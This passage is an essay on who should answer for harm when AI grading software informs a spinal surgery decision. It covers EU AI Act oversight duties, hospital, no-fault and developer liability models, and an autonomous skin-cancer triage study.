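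Suppose first that all seven conditions hold. The hospital has tested the software, and the report gives an error rate of about 3 in 10 for "severe" grades in patients like this one. The surgeon opens the scan and calls the radiologist, who says that fluid is still visible around the nerve roots. The pain eases when the patient bends forward, months of physiotherapy have not helped, and the patient wants the operation. The surgeon records all this and operates, but the patient ends up worse.

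Under these conditions, the surgeon can explain the decision, and the patient, a court or a medical board can judge the explanation. They will probably find that nobody was at fault. But if the surgeon had never asked about posture, they could see the omission in the same records and fairly blame the surgeon, who would have no excuse.

Now suppose they fail. The canal, the grade, the operation and the result are the same, but the hospital has never tested the software. The software's report shows "severe" at the top and the radiologist's "moderate" on the second page. The images won't open in the clinic, appointments last ten minutes, and each month a manager emails a list of patients graded "severe" who have no surgery date. The surgeon books the operation. When the patient complains, the hospital replies that the surgeon made the final decision.

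The surgeon is still partly at fault for not asking whether the pain eases on bending, which takes a minute even in a bad clinic. But failing to notice the wrong grade was at most slightly the surgeon's fault. The people who bought the untested software and set the length of appointments had more influence over that, and the hospital's reply leaves them out. The patient has been given the surgeon's name and an apology, but the next patient will still get the same software and a ten-minute appointment.

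In version B, the manager's list would cause a different problem by pressuring surgeons to operate. It records every "severe" grade that did not lead to surgery but none that led to an unnecessary operation, so a surgeon who advises waiting has to defend that advice every month. The surgeon can still reject the grade, but can stop the emails only by operating.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

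The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for high-risk systems. Grading software would normally be high-risk, because EU law requires an outside body to assess this kind of medical device before sale.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

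Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which here is the hospital. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months.

These articles directly cover competence and authority, and they cover error rates to the extent that the developer's instructions include them. They do not guarantee surgeons any particular amount of time, although a patient's lawyer could argue that "support" includes it, and they do not require the hospital to tell surgeons how their patients fared. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this surgery, because the Norwegian register did not ask patients about their results until a year after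 the operation, but other laws on medical records may require a hospital to keep the logs for longer.

None of these duties applies to grading software yet, because an amending law postponed them in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. Software on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an older grading system to which the duties don't apply.

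### Other ways to divide the work

One person is now expected to explain the harm, pay for it and stop it from happening again. These tasks could go to different people. In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, an opinion piece for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Singer (2026) proposes that "liability should follow control, not tradition". Manufacturers would answer for defects in what they design, train and update, and clinicians for the decisions they actually control. The principle is sound, but it does not settle who is liable in version A, because the developer controlled the cutoff, the hospital the appointment and the surgeon the booking.

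| Arrangement | Who explains | Who pays | Who can prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon liable | The surgeon | The surgeon's insurer | The surgeon, but only for their own patients |
| Hospital liable | The surgeon and the hospital | The hospital | The hospital, for all its patients |
| Compensation without proof of fault | Whoever a complaints body questions | A public fund or shared insurance | Whoever receives and acts on the fund's data |
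| Autonomous software, developer liable | The developer | The developer or its insurer | The developer, at every hospital using the software |

Under hospital liability, which lawyers call enterprise liability, the hospital would pay for negligence in its care even if the surgeon was an independent contractor. NHS trusts already do something close to this for the surgeons they employ. President Clinton's advisers considered a version for the United States in 1993, but doctors' organisations opposed it and it did not become law. The main argument for it here is that the hospital controls most of the seven conditions, so having to pay for every careless operation would give it a reason to test the software and lengthen appointments.

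The main danger is that the hospital may restrict its surgeons' decisions to limit its costs. If its lawyers think juries punish doctors who reject an AI grade, it might tell surgeons to follow the grades, which would remove the authority that makes their judgement useful. Surgeons who never pay damages might also take less care, although the medical board could still discipline them.

Under New Zealand's no-fault scheme, patients generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme covers an injury only if it is not an ordinary consequence of the treatment, and it does not pay merely because the treatment failed. The patient in version A would probably be covered for an unexpected nerve injury but perhaps not for pain that simply got worse. The scheme can also cover a failure to treat, but the courts have read "failure" as requiring some departure from proper care. The patient's claim in version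 B would therefore still depend on whether the surgeon should have operated.

A separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, investigates complaints and can require doctors and hospitals to explain themselves. Patients can therefore get an explanation without winning damages, and surgeons can admit a mistake without risking a large award against them. The arrangement is weak on prevention, because if the fund's staff pay every claim without asking about the software, they will not notice that one product keeps appearing in the claims.

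### Software that decides without a doctor

In the last arrangement, the AI makes the decision without a human. *A Delphi consensus statement for digital surgery*, which reports the agreed views of an expert panel, cites American Medical Association guidance that the creators of autonomous AI should assume liability. At least one company, the maker of IDx-DR, has said it would take responsibility for its software's diagnoses and carry malpractice insurance. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images.

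HealthDay (2026) describes a larger example from skin cancer, a study that Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented in the autumn of 2026. Software at two hospital sites assessed patients on an urgent skin cancer pathway. It checked that each image was of the right kind and good enough to use, then classified the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. If it classed the lesion as benign, it discharged the patient without a clinician reviewing the case. A dermatologist assessed high-risk cases remotely.

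The pathway handled 8,391 patients, and 86% consented to an autonomous decision. The software marked 37% of patients for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were actually discharged, or between about 2,100 and 2,600 people in total. Biopsy rates were 26% to 29%, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care, and the researchers estimate that the pathway increased clinicians' capacity by 62%.

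HealthDay reports that missed cancers were rare and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. This is encouraging, but a missed melanoma may take time to become apparent, and the patients in the different pathways may not have been comparable. A skincare brand owned by L'Oréal partly funded the study. HealthDay does not say who would be liable if the software discharged a patient with cancer.

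No clinician signs off on discharges in this pathway, so nobody can become a moral crumple zone, meaning a person blamed for a system's error that they had little control over, when a discharge is wrong. The hospital and the developer would have to answer for the software's error rate, which they can measure by following the discharged patients and counting the cancers. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious lesion was malignant.

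The decision to operate on a spine is poorly suited to developer liability. No biopsy can show whether the 68-year-old should have had surgery, and the answer depends on an examination and on what the patient wants, neither of which is in the scan. The software's grade is better suited. A developer could accept liability for how often its "severe" grades are wrong, as IDx-DR's maker did for its diagnoses, and leave the surgeon to answer for the recommendation. The developer would then need to know how its software performed at each hospital, rather than relying on a surgeon to find out in a ten-minute appointment.
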